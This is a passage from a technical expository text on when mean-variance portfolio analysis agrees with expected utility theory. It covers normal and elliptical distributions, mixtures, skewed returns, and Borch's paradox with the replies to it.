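and prefers the other lottery if k is larger. Between a normal lottery with mean 80 and standard deviation 32 and one with mean 68 and standard deviation 16, opinion divides at k = 1/32. Among normal lotteries the mean-variance rule and second-order dominance are thus the same ranking.

Higher orders of stochastic dominance narrow the group of people who have to agree by adding conditions on the third derivative of utility, then the fourth, and so on, with alternating signs. Narrowing the group sharpened the rule for quadratic utility, but Sayit (2026), in *Efficient frontiers for portfolios under SSD and law-invariant risk measures*, proves that for normal lotteries the ranking is the same at every order from the second upwards. This is because the derivatives of exponential utility alternate in sign at every order, so the people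 who disagree about the two lotteries above satisfy every added condition. An adviser who knows only that clients are risk averse and returns are normal can therefore discard everything outside the mean-variance efficient set, but has no grounds for discarding anything within it.

### Payoffs without a lower limit

A normal distribution always gives some probability to negative wealth, where many of the most popular utility functions are not defined. Boyle and Conniffe, in *Compatibility of Expected Utility and µ/σ Approaches to Risk*, observe that neither log x nor x raised to a power between 0 and 1 has an expected value under normality, and they therefore regard the normal case as "greatly constrained". For instance, the person with square-root utility from the earlier sections cannot evaluate any normal lottery except a sure amount.

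How much this matters depends on the spread. A normal lottery with a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 16 gives negative wealth about one time in 94,000. One could replace the utility function near zero with a straight line that extends into negative wealth, and the choice of slope would hardly affect any decision unless the line were very steep. With lottery A's standard deviation of 32, negative wealth occurs about one time in 60, and the arbitrary slope could well determine the ranking. Cutting off the distribution at zero also makes expected logarithmic utility finite, but the payoffs then no longer have the form μ + σz with the same z for every lottery, so Tobin's derivation no longer applies.

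Utility functions that are defined for all levels of wealth can fail too, if utility falls too fast as losses grow. Johnstone and Lindley report a condition from the economist John Chipman (1973) that prevents this:

|u(x)| ≤ c·e^(bx²), for some positive constants b and c.

The density of a normal distribution shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2σ²), so the bound keeps expected utility finite for variances below 1/(2b). To cover normal lotteries with any variance, the bound must hold for every positive b, though c may depend on b. Exponential utility meets this stricter condition because x² eventually outgrows kx. For a risk-averse person, the condition restricts utility only for losses, since an increasing concave function cannot rise faster than a straight line.

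### Which indifference curves are possible

Normality allows a wide choice of utility functions, but not every plausible set of indifference curves comes from one of them. The effect of σ on V was the average of z × u′(μ + σz). Because the derivative of e^(−z²/2) is −z × e^(−z²/2), integration by parts turns this into σ times the average of u″(μ + σz). Differentiating V twice with respect to μ also gives the average of u″(μ + σz). Hence

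(1/σ) × ∂V/∂σ = ∂²V/∂μ².

According to Johnstone and Lindley, Chipman proved that this equation is sufficient as well as necessary, so a function V that satisfies both it and the growth condition is the expected value of some utility function over normal lotteries. Bardsley (1993) notes in *Mean variance preferences and the heat equation* that physicists know the equation as the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads along a rod. The mean corresponds to position and the variance to time. At zero variance, V is the utility function itself, and it becomes smoother as the variance grows, just as an uneven temperature evens out over time. Bardsley gives a simpler proof of a more general result that does not require normality.

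The equation applies to expected utility, not to the certainty equivalent. To test a set of indifference curves, one therefore has to ask whether some increasing function of the score satisfies it. Consider scores of the form μ − h(σ), where h is a penalty that depends only on the standard deviation, and let V = g(μ − h(σ)). Substituting this into Chipman's equation gives

−h′(σ)/σ = g″/g′.

The left-hand side depends only on σ and the right-hand side only on the score, so both must equal a constant, −k. Then h(σ) is kσ²/2, up to a constant, and g is exponential. For normal lotteries, the mean minus a multiple of the variance is therefore the only formula of this kind that agrees with expected utility for a risk-averse person. The mean minus half the standard deviation, for example, does not come from any utility function, because its indifference curves have a positive slope even at zero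 risk, where Tobin showed that they must be flat.

Johnstone and Lindley complain that teachers and textbooks commonly draw any convex indifference curves that look sensible, as if investors could have whatever curves they liked. Anyone who wants to justify the curves by the axioms of expected utility has to derive them from a utility function.

### Blends and mixtures of normal lotteries

An investor who combines assets needs the combinations to be normal as well. The usual assumption is joint normality, which means that every weighted sum of the assets' payoffs is normal. Pennacchi's *Mean-variance analysis* uses this assumption to show that the expected utility of wealth depends only on the portfolio's mean and variance. Each asset being normal on its own is not enough. Suppose one asset pays z, which is normal with mean zero, and another pays z or −z, depending on a fair coin toss. Both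 payoffs are normal, but an even blend of the two pays zero half the time and z otherwise, so it is not normal.

Even when lotteries are jointly normal, a probability mixture of them need not be normal. A person with exponential utility and k = 1 values a normal lottery at μ − σ²/2. This is −0.5 for N(0, 1), the normal lottery with mean 0 and variance 1, and 3.5 for N(4, 1). An even mixture of the two has mean 2 and variance 1 + ¼ × 4² = 5, so the formula gives 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, the same as for N(0, 1). But the mixture replaces N(0, 1) half the time with N(4, 1), which is much better, so by independence the person must strictly prefer the mixture to N(0, 1).

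The person's actual preferences respect this. The average of e^(−x) is e^0.5 for N(0, 1) and e^(−3.5) for N(4, 1), so the mixture's average is ½(e^0.5 + e^(−3.5)), or about 0.839. The certainty equivalent is −log 0.839, which is about 0.175. The mistake comes from applying a formula for normal lotteries to one that is not normal, rather than from the axioms or the utility function. The table repeats the calculation for even mixtures of N(0, 1) with lotteries that have other means.

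| N(0, 1) mixed evenly with | Mean | Variance | Score by the formula | True certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.125 | −0.120 |
| N(2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.066 |
| N(4, 1) | 2 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.175 |
| N(6, 1) | 3 | 10 | −2 | 0.191 |

The formula is almost exact when the means are one standard deviation apart. Once the gap exceeds two standard deviations, the score it gives the mixture falls as the better lottery improves. In the last row, it ranks the mixture below N(0, 1), even though the mixture first-order dominates N(0, 1).

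Johnstone and Lindley call it "self-defeating" to admit only normal lotteries, because anyone can create a mixture by randomising. The axioms concern mixtures, so a person who obeys them must have preferences about lotteries that the indifference curves do not cover.

### The reply from Chipman and Baron

Baron (1977), building on Chipman, replied that a risk-averse investor who can divide money freely between assets has no use for mixtures. Let two assets pay x and y, and compare a blend with share α in the first to a mixture that picks the first with probability α. In every state of the world, concavity gives

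u(αx + (1 − α)y) ≥ αu(x) + (1 − α)u(y).

Averaging both sides gives the expected utility of the blend on the left and that of the mixture on the right. So the blend is at least as good as the mixture, and strictly better if utility is strictly concave and the payoffs sometimes differ. For example, a person with k = 1/128 is indifferent between a sure 72 and a normal lottery with mean 76 and standard deviation 32. An even mixture of the two is also worth 72, but an even blend has a mean of 74 and a standard deviation of 16, and is worth 73. If the assets are jointly normal, any blend of them is also normal, so the same indifference curves apply to it.

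This answers the complaint that people can always create mixtures for themselves. For someone who obeys the axioms, there is an even shorter answer. The expected utility of a mixture is the average of its components' expected utilities, so it never exceeds that of the better component, and a person who can have either component gains nothing by tossing a coin. This holds whether or not the options are divisible. (People do sometimes buy mixtures. Johnstone and Lindley mention a commercially successful "mystery bet", which gives the buyer a bet on a random horse.)

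Neither answer helps when only the mixture is on offer. Suppose that a firm's shares will pay N(4, 1) if it wins a lawsuit and N(0, 1) if it loses, with equal chances. Nobody can buy shares in the winning firm alone, or a blend of the winning and losing firms, because only one of the two will ever exist. An investor with k = 1 should prefer the shares, which are worth 0.175, to a sure 0, but the formula values them at −0.5 and so ranks them below the sure 0. A regulator's ruling or a change of government can split a firm's prospects in the same way, and Johnstone and Lindley note that Baron discussed such cases. The problem also arises outside the stock market when choices are indivisible. Suppose that an employer assigns graduates to one of two posts by lot. A graduate who joins can neither choose the better post nor take half of each, and so has to value the mixture to compare the job with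 another employer's offer.

Johnstone and Lindley suggest that this may be the usual condition of investing. So many unobserved factors affect a company that an investor's beliefs about any share are a mixture of the distributions that would apply under each of them. The reply would then help very little if mixtures were never normal, but some are. If the investor's uncertainty about a share's mean return is itself normal, the mixture is exactly normal, with a larger variance. Normality fails when events separate the possible means into a few widely spaced groups, as the lawsuit does, or change the variance.

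### What Baron claimed about quadratic utility

Later descriptions of Baron's conclusion seem to conflict. According to Wong, Baron showed that even when every return is normal, a mean-variance ranking can be consistent with the axioms only if utility is quadratic. Johnstone and Lindley say Baron defended the normal case, holding that when returns are normal, people with essentially any increasing utility function can draw indifference curves.

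Wong's version is false as a statement about normal lotteries alone, because exponential utility is a counterexample. It also conflicts with Wong's own results on the slope and curvature of indifference curves, which hold for every increasing and concave utility function when returns are normal. In *Two Moment Decision Models and Expected Utility Maximization*, Meyer reports that Baron proved quadratic utility is necessary when the lotteries are "not restricted in any way", a condition missing from Wong's version.

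Mixtures may explain how the two versions arose. A sure amount counts as a normal lottery with zero variance, and mixtures of sure amounts include every lottery with a finite number of payoffs. Admitting all mixtures of normal lotteries therefore removes the restriction to normality, and the proof that utility must be quadratic applies again. Baron most likely made two compatible claims. The first is that a person who ranks all lotteries by mean and variance, including mixtures of normal ones, must have quadratic utility. The second is that an investor who chooses only among jointly normal assets and portfolios of them need not have quadratic utility, as long as the investor's indifference curves come from a utility function. Johnstone and Lindley extend the second claim to the capital asset pricing model, whose investors can have non-quadratic utility functions if the assets are normal and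 freely divisible.

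## Distributions wider than the normal

Tobin's derivation makes little use of the normal distribution, since the z in the formula μ + σz could have almost any other distribution, as long as it is the same for every lottery. Meyer (1987), who regarded quadratic utility and normality as either theoretically deficient or at odds with the evidence, turned this observation into a more general justification for mean-variance analysis.

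### The location-scale condition

A set of lotteries satisfies the location-scale condition if each has the same distribution as a shifted and positively rescaled version of any other. The mean and standard deviation then determine the whole distribution, so expected utility depends only on these two numbers. The distributions need not be symmetric or have a single peak. According to Meyer, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz mentioned the condition in passing in 1970, but it went unused until the economist Hans-Werner Sinn used it in a 1983 book.

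The earlier lottery that pays 132 with probability 0.2 and 52 otherwise is 68 + 32z, where z is 2 with probability 0.2 and −0.5 otherwise. A lottery that pays 100 with probability 0.2 and 45 otherwise belongs to the same family because it has the same z. The first lottery's mirror image does not belong to it, because its rare outcome is a large loss. *Skewness Preference, Risk Taking and Expected Utility Maximisation* points out that all members of a family have the same standardised skewness, so the condition allows skewed lotteries only if they are all equally skewed.

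Without symmetry, we can no longer show that expected utility falls with σ by pairing each z with −z. *Mean-Scale Indifference Curves* (McCulloch, 2008) gives a proof that works for distributions of any shape. The effect of σ on expected utility is the average of z × u′(μ + σz). If marginal utility were constant at u′(μ), this average would be zero, because z has a mean of zero. With concave utility, marginal utility is lower than u′(μ) when z is positive and higher when z is negative. This makes the positive terms smaller and the negative terms more negative, so the average is negative. The rest of Tobin's argument still holds, and the indifference curves again start flat and get steeper as the standard deviation rises.

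The slope of the indifference curves also depends on wealth. At a given standard deviation, the slope falls as the mean rises if absolute risk aversion is decreasing, and stays the same if it is constant. Sinn (1990) adds in *Expected Utility, μ-σ Preferences, and Linear Distribution Classes* that at a given mean, the slope rises with the standard deviation unless absolute risk aversion rises faster than it does for a quadratic utility function whose satiation point is at that mean.

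The curves differ from one shape to another. The table shows how much a person with exponential utility and k = 1/32 would give up, relative to the mean, to avoid the risk in lotteries of four shapes.

| Shape of z | Standard deviation 16 | Standard deviation 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| 1 or −1 with equal chances | 3.84 | 13.88 |
| 2 with probability 0.2, otherwise −0.5 | 3.07 | 9.51 |
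| −2 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.5 | 4.93 | 21.58 |

Each row's mean-variance function is correct only for its own family, so μ − kσ²/2 is right only for the first row. The table also confirms McCulloch's remark that the curves need not be convex when plotted against variance instead of standard deviation. Quadrupling the variance multiplies the amount subtracted from μ by less than four in the second and third rows and by more than four in the last.

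Mean-variance analysis is not justified merely because returns come from a two-parameter family of distributions. Meyer reports that Rothschild and Stiglitz constructed such a family in which risk-averse people prefer a higher variance at the same mean. Beta distributions, which can describe payoffs with fixed upper and lower limits, give a milder example. *A lattice approach to the Beta distribution induced by stochastic dominance* (2021) shows that two of them can have the same variance and different means without either second-order dominating the other. For example, two Beta distributions of payoffs between 0 and 100 can both have a variance of 1,000, with means of 80 and 50. The mean-variance rule ranks the first higher, but the first has nearly twice the chance of paying less than 0.1 (0.8 percent against 0.4 percent). Someone who needs 0.1 and has no use for more prefers the second.

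Within a location-scale family, every risk-averse person accepts the mean-variance rule's rankings, but the rule can miss some cases of dominance. For example, suppose lottery C pays 52 or 84 and a new lottery pays 60 or 120, each with equal chances. Both have the shape in the table's second row. The new lottery first-order dominates C, but the rule does not rank them because the new lottery also has a higher variance. Wong gives similar examples. They arise only if z has a lowest possible value and the lottery with the higher mean and variance also has the higher minimum payoff. If z has no lower limit, as with the normal distribution, the lottery with the higher variance is always worse far enough into the lower tail, and the rule agrees exactly with second-order dominance.

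### One risky asset and a safe one

An investor who divides money between a safe asset and one risky asset always faces a location-scale family, whatever the risky asset's distribution. Suppose the safe return is zero, and the risky asset gains 100 percent with probability 0.2 and loses 10 percent otherwise. Its average return is 12 percent, with a standard deviation of 44 percent. With a wealth of 50, the investor could choose among these holdings:

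| Amount in the risky asset | Payoff with probability 0.2 | Payoff otherwise | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 25 | 75 | 47.5 | 53 | 11 |
| 50 | 100 | 45 | 56 | 22 |

Every payoff is μ + σz, with z from the table's third row. Expected utility is therefore an exact function of the mean and standard deviation, even though the returns are highly skewed. The person with square-root utility could not evaluate a risky normal lottery, but can evaluate these payoffs because wealth stays positive. Selling the risky asset short would produce the mirror-image shape, but no risk-averse investor would short an asset with a higher average return than the safe one.

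Meyer observes that many economic models have a single random quantity that affects the outcome linearly. In Agnar Sandmo's 1971 model, for instance, a firm chooses its output before it knows the price. Its profit is the price times output, minus costs, so each output level shifts and rescales the same random price. The condition fails if profit depends nonlinearly on the price, and it usually fails if there is a second source of risk.

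The structure also answers an objection that the economist Martin Feldstein raised in 1969. Feldstein considered lognormal payoffs, meaning payoffs whose logarithm is normal, and an investor with logarithmic utility. The certainty equivalent is then

μ²/√(μ² + σ²).

The indifference curves are convex only while σ is below about 0.71 times μ, and then start to flatten. A risk-averse investor could therefore seem to prefer either of two extreme portfolios to one in between. Feldstein illustrated this with one risky asset and one safe asset, but several critics replied that this case satisfies the location-scale condition, as Boyle and Conniffe explain. A blend of cash and a lognormal asset is not itself lognormal, so curves for comparing lognormal lotteries do not apply to it. Feldstein's curves are correct when the options are all lognormal, as incomes in different occupations might be. Boyle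 and Conniffe show that expected utility in such cases still rises with the mean and falls with the standard deviation, provided utility is concave in the logarithm of the payoff.

### Several assets and elliptical distributions

With two or more risky assets, every blend has a return distribution of the same shape if the assets' joint distribution is elliptical, as Joel Owen and Ramon Rabinovitch, and Gary Chamberlain, showed in separate articles in 1983. Giving each asset the same shape is not enough. For example, if two independent assets each pay 1 or −1 with equal chances, an even blend of them pays 1, 0 or −1, so its distribution has a different shape.

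One can generate an elliptical distribution in three steps. Pick a random direction U, with all directions equally likely. Multiply it by a random length R that is independent of the direction. Then stretch the result with a fixed matrix A and add the vector of means, m. A portfolio with holdings h in the various assets pays

h·m + R × (Aᵀh)·U.

Since all directions are equally likely, the distribution of (Aᵀh)·U depends only on the length of the vector Aᵀh. Every portfolio's payoff is therefore distributed as μ + σz, with the same z, and the holdings affect only μ and σ.

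The multivariate t distribution belongs to this class despite its fat tails. It arises when jointly normal returns are all multiplied by the same random factor, which makes every asset more volatile in some periods than in others. Because all the assets share this factor, diversification cannot remove it, and every portfolio has equally fat tails. With five degrees of freedom, a return more than four standard deviations below the mean occurs about once in 560 draws, compared with about once in 32,000 for a normal distribution. Independent assets that each have a t distribution are not in this class, because combining them in a portfolio produces a distribution closer to normal.

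The t distribution allows more realistic lotteries than the normal, but its fat tails restrict the utility function. With five degrees of freedom, expected utility is finite only if utility falls more slowly than the fifth power of a loss. Exponential utility, which gave the textbook formula under normal returns, falls faster than this, so a person who has it would refuse to hold even the smallest amount of an asset with these returns.

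When returns are elliptical and expected utility is finite, every risk-averse investor wants the highest mean for a given standard deviation. With a safe asset, the same mix of risky assets achieves this at every standard deviation, so investors need only two funds, the safe asset and that mix. Economists call this two-fund separation. People with different utility functions hold different amounts of the risky fund, but none would gain from a different mix. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, extends the result to investors who measure risk by their average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes, and finds that it fails when portfolios differ in their standardised tail shape.

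Sornette, Simonetti and Andersen (1998) argue in *"Nonlinear" covariance matrix and portfolio theory for non-Gaussian multivariate distributions* that for most elliptical distributions the portfolio weights also affect the shape of the portfolio's distribution, so minimising variance could make extreme losses more likely. The derivation above shows that this cannot happen with a fixed set of assets. They draw on a result by Yutaka Kano (1994) about a different problem. If an analyst uses the same density formula for two assets as for three, the two models can imply differently shaped return distributions for the same asset. The multivariate t and other mixtures of normal distributions avoid this inconsistency.

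### What Chamberlain characterised

Chamberlain showed that, when there is a safe asset, the mean and variance of every portfolio determine its whole distribution if and only if the joint distribution is elliptical. But Framstad (2026), in *Weighted selection from elliptical distributions*, points out that this theorem covers every possible level of final wealth, with initial wealth free to vary.

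This freedom rules out skewness. A set of risky holdings and its exact opposite, which sells whatever the first buys, have the same variance, and adding enough initial wealth to one of them gives them the same mean. If mean and variance determine the distribution, the two must have identical distributions. But opposite holdings have mirror-image distributions, so each distribution must be symmetric.

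Without a safe asset, Chamberlain found a wider class. In its main case, each asset's return is a multiple of a common factor V, which can have any shape as long as its variance is finite and its mean is not zero, plus elliptical noise with a mean of zero. A portfolio then pays

bV + se,

where b is its exposure to V, s is the amount of noise and e is noise of a standard size. The portfolio's mean is b times the mean of V, so the mean determines b. Given b, the variance determines s. Together, b and s determine the whole distribution, even if V is highly skewed. Framstad observes that the same reasoning works with a safe asset if initial wealth is fixed and the formula describes returns in excess of the safe return. An investor choosing a portfolio today does have a fixed initial wealth, so this version fits the usual problem better than the one that requires symmetry.

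### The dispute over skewed returns

In *Justifying Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection when Asset Returns Are Skewed*, Schuhmacher, Kohrs and Auer (2021) prove that, with a safe asset and portfolio weights that add up to one, mean and variance determine every portfolio's return distribution if and only if asset returns follow a specific skew-elliptical distribution. They report that tests do not reject this distribution for typical share portfolios, and they conclude that skewed returns are no reason to reject mean-variance analysis. A later restatement, *Rehabilitating Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2023), calls the contrary view a "widespread fallacy", but *Asset Returns, Portfolio Choice, and Proportional Wealth Taxation* (2026) still describes the elliptical class as the broadest for which the full theory is known to hold.

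Samartzis and Pittis (2022), in *On The Equivalence Of The Mean Variance Criterion And Stochastic Dominance Criteria*, accept the theorem but deny that it makes the mean-variance rule agree with second-order dominance. They generated pairs of lotteries with skew-normal distributions, a skewed variant of the normal, and found that some risk-averse investors disagreed with the rule's rankings.

The two positions are compatible because choosing a portfolio is a different problem from comparing two given lotteries. Let V be a gain of 3 with probability 0.98 and a loss of 47 with probability 0.02, which has mean 2 and standard deviation 7. One unit of the first asset pays V more than the safe asset, and one unit of the second pays ½V + 8e more, where e is standard normal noise independent of V.

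| | Mean | Standard deviation | Certainty equivalent with exponential utility, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of the first asset | 2 | 7 | −10.7 |
| One unit of the second asset | 1 | 8.7 | −3.7 |
| Half a unit of the first asset | 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.23 units of the first asset | 0.46 | 1.6 | 0.27 |

The rule ranks the first asset above the second because it has a higher mean and a lower variance. But the investor in the table, who fears the loss of 47, prefers the second. Samartzis and Pittis found this kind of disagreement. Mean and variance determine the distribution of every portfolio here, but raising the mean at a constant variance replaces symmetric noise with exposure to a crash, which some investors don't want.

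An investor who can divide money freely never has to make this choice. Half a unit of the first asset has the same exposure to V as a unit of the second, without the noise, so every risk-averse person prefers it. More generally, all portfolios in the model with the same mean have the same exposure to V, so a higher variance means only more noise. Each risk-averse investor therefore picks a portfolio with the lowest variance for its mean, which is what Markowitz's method finds. In the example, they all hold a mix of the safe asset and the first asset, and the investor in the table does best with about 0.23 units of the first asset. Schuhmacher and colleagues are therefore right about portfolio selection, although someone who must take one of two indivisible lotteries cannot rely on the rule, as Samartzis and Pittis correctly argue.

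The result for portfolios also assumes that an asset's expected return in excess of the safe return is proportional to its exposure to the skewed factor V. This is a strong assumption, because it means that an asset with no exposure to V earns no more on average than the safe asset, however noisy its returns are.

### When investors need more than two funds

If assets can also differ in expected return for reasons unrelated to V, a portfolio's mean no longer determines its exposure to V, and two portfolios with the same mean and variance can have different skewness. Yusif Simaan (1993) found that investors then need three funds. No single risky fund suits all investors because they differ in how much expected return they will give up to avoid exposure to V.

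Many familiar skewed distributions are of this kind. Gan (2013), in *Portfolio Selection with Skew Normal Asset Returns*, shows that the standard multivariate skew-normal distribution is a special case of Simaan's model. Two of the three funds come from mean-variance analysis, and the third accounts for skewness. *Multivariate location-scale mixtures of normals and mean-variance-skewness portfolio allocation* reaches a similar conclusion for another broad class, where a portfolio is characterised by its mean, variance and skewness. Despite its name, this class does not satisfy Meyer's location-scale condition. So knowing that returns are "skew-elliptical" in the general sense is not enough to justify using mean and variance alone.

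Framstad generalises Simaan's result to selection-elliptical distributions. These arise when asset returns and q other variables are jointly elliptical, and only the draws in which those other variables fall within some region are kept. With a single normal variable and the region above zero, this produces the skew-normal distribution. Framstad proves that the resulting returns are the sum of fixed means, exposures to the q variables, and an elliptical term whose direction is independent of everything else. In general, investors then need q + 2 funds, including the safe asset.

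The proof replaces any portfolio with a blend of these funds that has the same exposures, the same amount of noise and at least as high a mean. The blend has the same distribution as the original portfolio plus a constant that is zero or positive, so it is at least as good for everyone who prefers more money. Unlike Simaan's theorem, the proof does not assume that investors are risk averse or that the amount of noise is independent of the skewed variables.

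## Borch's paradox and the choice of dominated lotteries

Investors who apply a mean-variance function to lotteries with any payoff distribution can choose less money over more. Suppose an investor can take a free ticket that pays 100 with probability 1 percent and nothing otherwise. The ticket has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01 × 100² − 1² = 99. If the investor scores lotteries by the mean minus 0.05 times the variance, the ticket scores 1 − 4.95 = −3.95. Having no ticket scores 0, so the investor turns the ticket down. Yet the investor could not lose money by taking it, and the ticket first-order dominates having no ticket.

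The mean-variance rule avoids this mistake. The ticket has the higher mean and the higher variance, so the rule leaves the two options unranked. The rule never ranks a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it, because the dominating lottery always has the higher mean. Johnstone and Lindley credit this result to Peter Fishburn (1980). The objection therefore applies mainly to mean-variance functions. It applies to the rule only in that "no ticket" stays in the efficient set, so an investor might still pick it.

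### Why no choice of weight avoids the problem

The example does not depend on the prize being unlikely. The table keeps the prize at 100 and raises the chance of winning.

| Chance of winning 100 | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.05 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 99 | −3.95 |
| 10% | 10 | 900 | −35 |
| 40% | 40 | 2,400 | −80 |
| 80% | 80 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The score falls as the chance of winning rises, until that chance reaches 40 percent. At 40 percent, the investor would be indifferent between accepting the free ticket and losing 80 for certain. Even an investor who could take any fraction of the 1 percent ticket would keep only about a tenth of it.

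A smaller weight on variance only moves the problem to larger prizes. Cox (2008), in *Why Risk Is Not Variance*, proves that if an indifference curve through the origin slopes upwards, the person must reject some prospects that might gain and cannot lose. The proof does not use the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. One way to see the result is to ask which means and variances a free ticket can have. A ticket that pays G with probability p has mean m = pG and variance m(G − m). To obtain any positive mean m and any variance v, we can therefore set

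G = m + v/m and p = m/G.

So every lottery with a positive mean has the same mean and variance as some free ticket. Take an even bet to win 12 or lose 10, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 121. Many people would reasonably turn it down. But a free ticket that pays 122 with probability 1/122 has the same mean and variance, so anyone who turns down the bet and looks only at these two numbers must also turn down the ticket. Such a person can accept every free ticket only by accepting every bet with a positive mean, however risky.

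Expected utility maximisers do not face this dilemma. For someone with exponential utility and k = 0.1, "mean minus 0.05 times the variance" is the correct formula when lotteries are normal. That person values the 1 percent ticket at about 0.10, which is a tenth of its mean but still positive.

### Borch's construction

In *A Note on Utility and Attitudes to Risk* (1963), Karl Borch asked whether a utility function of mean and variance exists and what shape it could have. In *A Note on Uncertainty and Indifference Curves* (1969), he argued that such a function cannot exist. He started with an investor who is indifferent between two pairs of mean and standard deviation, then constructed two lotteries with exactly those means and standard deviations, one of which is plainly better than the other.

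Consider a lottery that pays y with probability p and a lower amount x otherwise. Its mean is x + p(y − x), and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) × (y − x). Hence

mean = x + √(p/(1 − p)) × standard deviation.

If we raise the prize y and leave x and p alone, the lottery moves up a straight line on the graph of mean against standard deviation. Everyone who prefers more money prefers the lotteries further up the line. But the indifference curves of a risk-averse investor also slope upwards, so a straight line of this kind passes through any two points on the same curve. Let r be the slope of the line through (σ₁, μ₁) and (σ₂, μ₂). The two lotteries are then given by

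x = μ₁ − rσ₁

p = r²/(1 + r²)

y₁ = μ₁ + σ₁/r and y₂ = μ₂ + σ₂/r.

Borch stated equivalent formulas without explaining where they came from. Johnstone and Lindley recover them by solving the equations for the two means and two standard deviations. Their example is an investor who is indifferent between a mean of 10 with a variance of 225 and a mean of 20 with a variance of 625. The standard deviations are 15 and 25, so the slope is 1, p is one half and x is −5. The first lottery pays 25 or −5 with equal chances, and the second pays 45 or −5 with equal chances. Nobody who prefers more money could be indifferent between them. Yet an ordinary-looking mean-variance function, the mean minus 1/40 of the variance, gives both a score of 4.375.

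The same means and variances allow a second solution. Both lotteries pay 13.75 with probability 16/17, and otherwise the first loses 50 and the second pays 120. (Johnstone and Lindley's general formula for this last payoff has a sign error as printed and would give −80.) The investor is supposed to be indifferent between a small chance of a large loss and an equal chance of an even larger gain.

Borch concluded that "it is impossible to draw indifference curves in the E–S-plane", where E and S are the mean and standard deviation. In 1974 he wrote that students would still learn mean-variance analysis in class, with a warning that it "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice".

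### What the construction proves

Johnstone and Lindley think Borch's conclusion is too strong. They think his construction shows only that nobody can be indifferent between *every* lottery with the first mean and variance and *every* lottery with the second. It leaves open whether somebody could be indifferent between *some* lotteries with those means and variances.

The person with square-root utility is indifferent between a sure 64 and lottery A, which pays 36 or 100 with equal chances and has a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 32. With these figures, Borch's formulas give a sure 64 as the first lottery and, as the second, a lottery that pays 324 with probability 1/65 and 64 otherwise. The second lottery has the same mean and standard deviation as A, and it is obviously better than a sure 64. The square-root person values it at about 66.5. It is not paradoxical for this person to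 prefer the second lottery to a sure 64 while being indifferent between A and a sure 64, because A and the second lottery are different.

The narrower reading is enough to refute the claim that someone who prefers more money to less can rank all lotteries by mean and variance. It does not rule out a mean-variance function that applies only to normal lotteries. One normal lottery first-order dominates another only if the two have the same standard deviation and the first has the higher mean, so Borch's pairs cannot arise among normal lotteries.

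Indifference curves do exist even for lotteries with two equally likely payoffs, such as the 25 and 45 lotteries, but they cannot be as steep as the one in the example. Raising both the mean and the standard deviation by 1 adds 2 to the higher payoff and leaves the lower one unchanged, so an investor whose curve had a slope of 1 would place no value on a pure gain. Expected utility with an increasing utility function always gives a slope below 1. Borch's example shows what can go wrong when investors draw curves by intuition instead of deriving them from a utility function.

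### Baron's reply

David Baron (1977) accepted that Borch's investor makes an absurd choice, but attributed the absurdity to quadratic utility. Johnstone and Lindley report that he started from the result that only quadratic utility allows an investor to rank all lotteries by mean and variance. He then argued that an investor with quadratic utility can be indifferent between Borch's two lotteries only if one of the payoffs lies beyond the satiation point.

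With the numbers above, indifference requires the two lotteries to be equally far from the point (0, a):

(a − 10)² + 225 = (a − 20)² + 625.

The solution is a = 35. This investor assigns 25 and 45 the same utility because each is 10 away from the satiation point, and so does not care which one the winning ticket pays. The second pair of lotteries also gives a = 35, since −50 and 120 are each 85 away from 35. For an investor with a = 45, utility rises over all the payoffs in the first pair, so this investor prefers the lottery that pays 45, as anyone should.

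Each pair of Borch's lotteries shares the payoff x and the probability p, so their expected utilities are equal only if y₁ and y₂ have equal utility. An increasing utility function cannot satisfy this condition. A quadratic one can, but only if the higher of y₁ and y₂ exceeds a.

This is a complete defence of mean-variance analysis for people who have quadratic utility and face no payoff above a. It does not cover an investor who subtracts a fixed multiple of the variance from the mean, because that function is not the expected value of a quadratic utility function. It also does not cover someone who chooses a quadratic function to match their attitude to small risks and then applies it to large ones. At a wealth change of zero, a weight of 0.05 on variance corresponds to a = 10. With a prize of 100, a quadratic investor accepts the free ticket only if a is above 50, and avoids all such mistakes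 only if a is at least 100.

### Removing dominated options first

Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat (1969) replied to Borch that a risk-averse investor can be indifferent between two lotteries with different means only if the one with the higher mean also has the higher standard deviation, but that this condition is not sufficient. In Borch's example, one lottery first-order dominates the other. They therefore proposed removing every first-order dominated option before comparing means and variances. Johnstone and Lindley trace this two-stage procedure to Hanoch and Levy's article of the same year.

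Nobody who prefers more money can object to the first stage. When the only options are the free ticket and "no ticket", it removes "no ticket", and the investor takes the free ticket despite its score of −3.95. But the second stage still uses that score, which can affect the choice when there is a third option. Suppose the investor can also make a bet that pays 5 with probability 2 percent and loses 1 otherwise. The bet has a mean of −0.88 and a variance of about 0.71, so it scores about −0.92. The ticket does not first-order dominate the bet, because the bet has a higher chance of winning something. After the first stage removes "no ticket", the investor compares −0.92 with −3.95 and makes the bet.

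Every risk-averse person would rank the bet last of the three options. It loses money on average, so having no ticket is better, and the free ticket is better still. In pairwise choices, the same investor prefers the free ticket to no ticket, no ticket to the bet, and the bet to the free ticket. These preferences form a cycle, which violates the transitivity axiom.

The procedure works better with the mean-variance rule than with a mean-variance function, provided that the investor applies both tests to the full list before removing anything. "No ticket" then eliminates the bet, which has a lower mean and a higher variance, and the ticket eliminates "no ticket". If the first stage removes "no ticket" before the investor applies the rule, the rule cannot rank the ticket and the bet, so the bet survives.

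Screening also misses options that are very nearly dominated. If the 1 percent ticket costs 0.01 instead of nothing, it no longer dominates having no ticket, because the buyer will probably lose that 0.01. Both options therefore pass the first stage, but the ticket scores −3.96 and the investor again turns it down. A sensible evaluation would not change from acceptance to firm refusal because of such a small price. The person with exponential utility and k = 0.1 still values the ticket at about 0.09 after paying for it.

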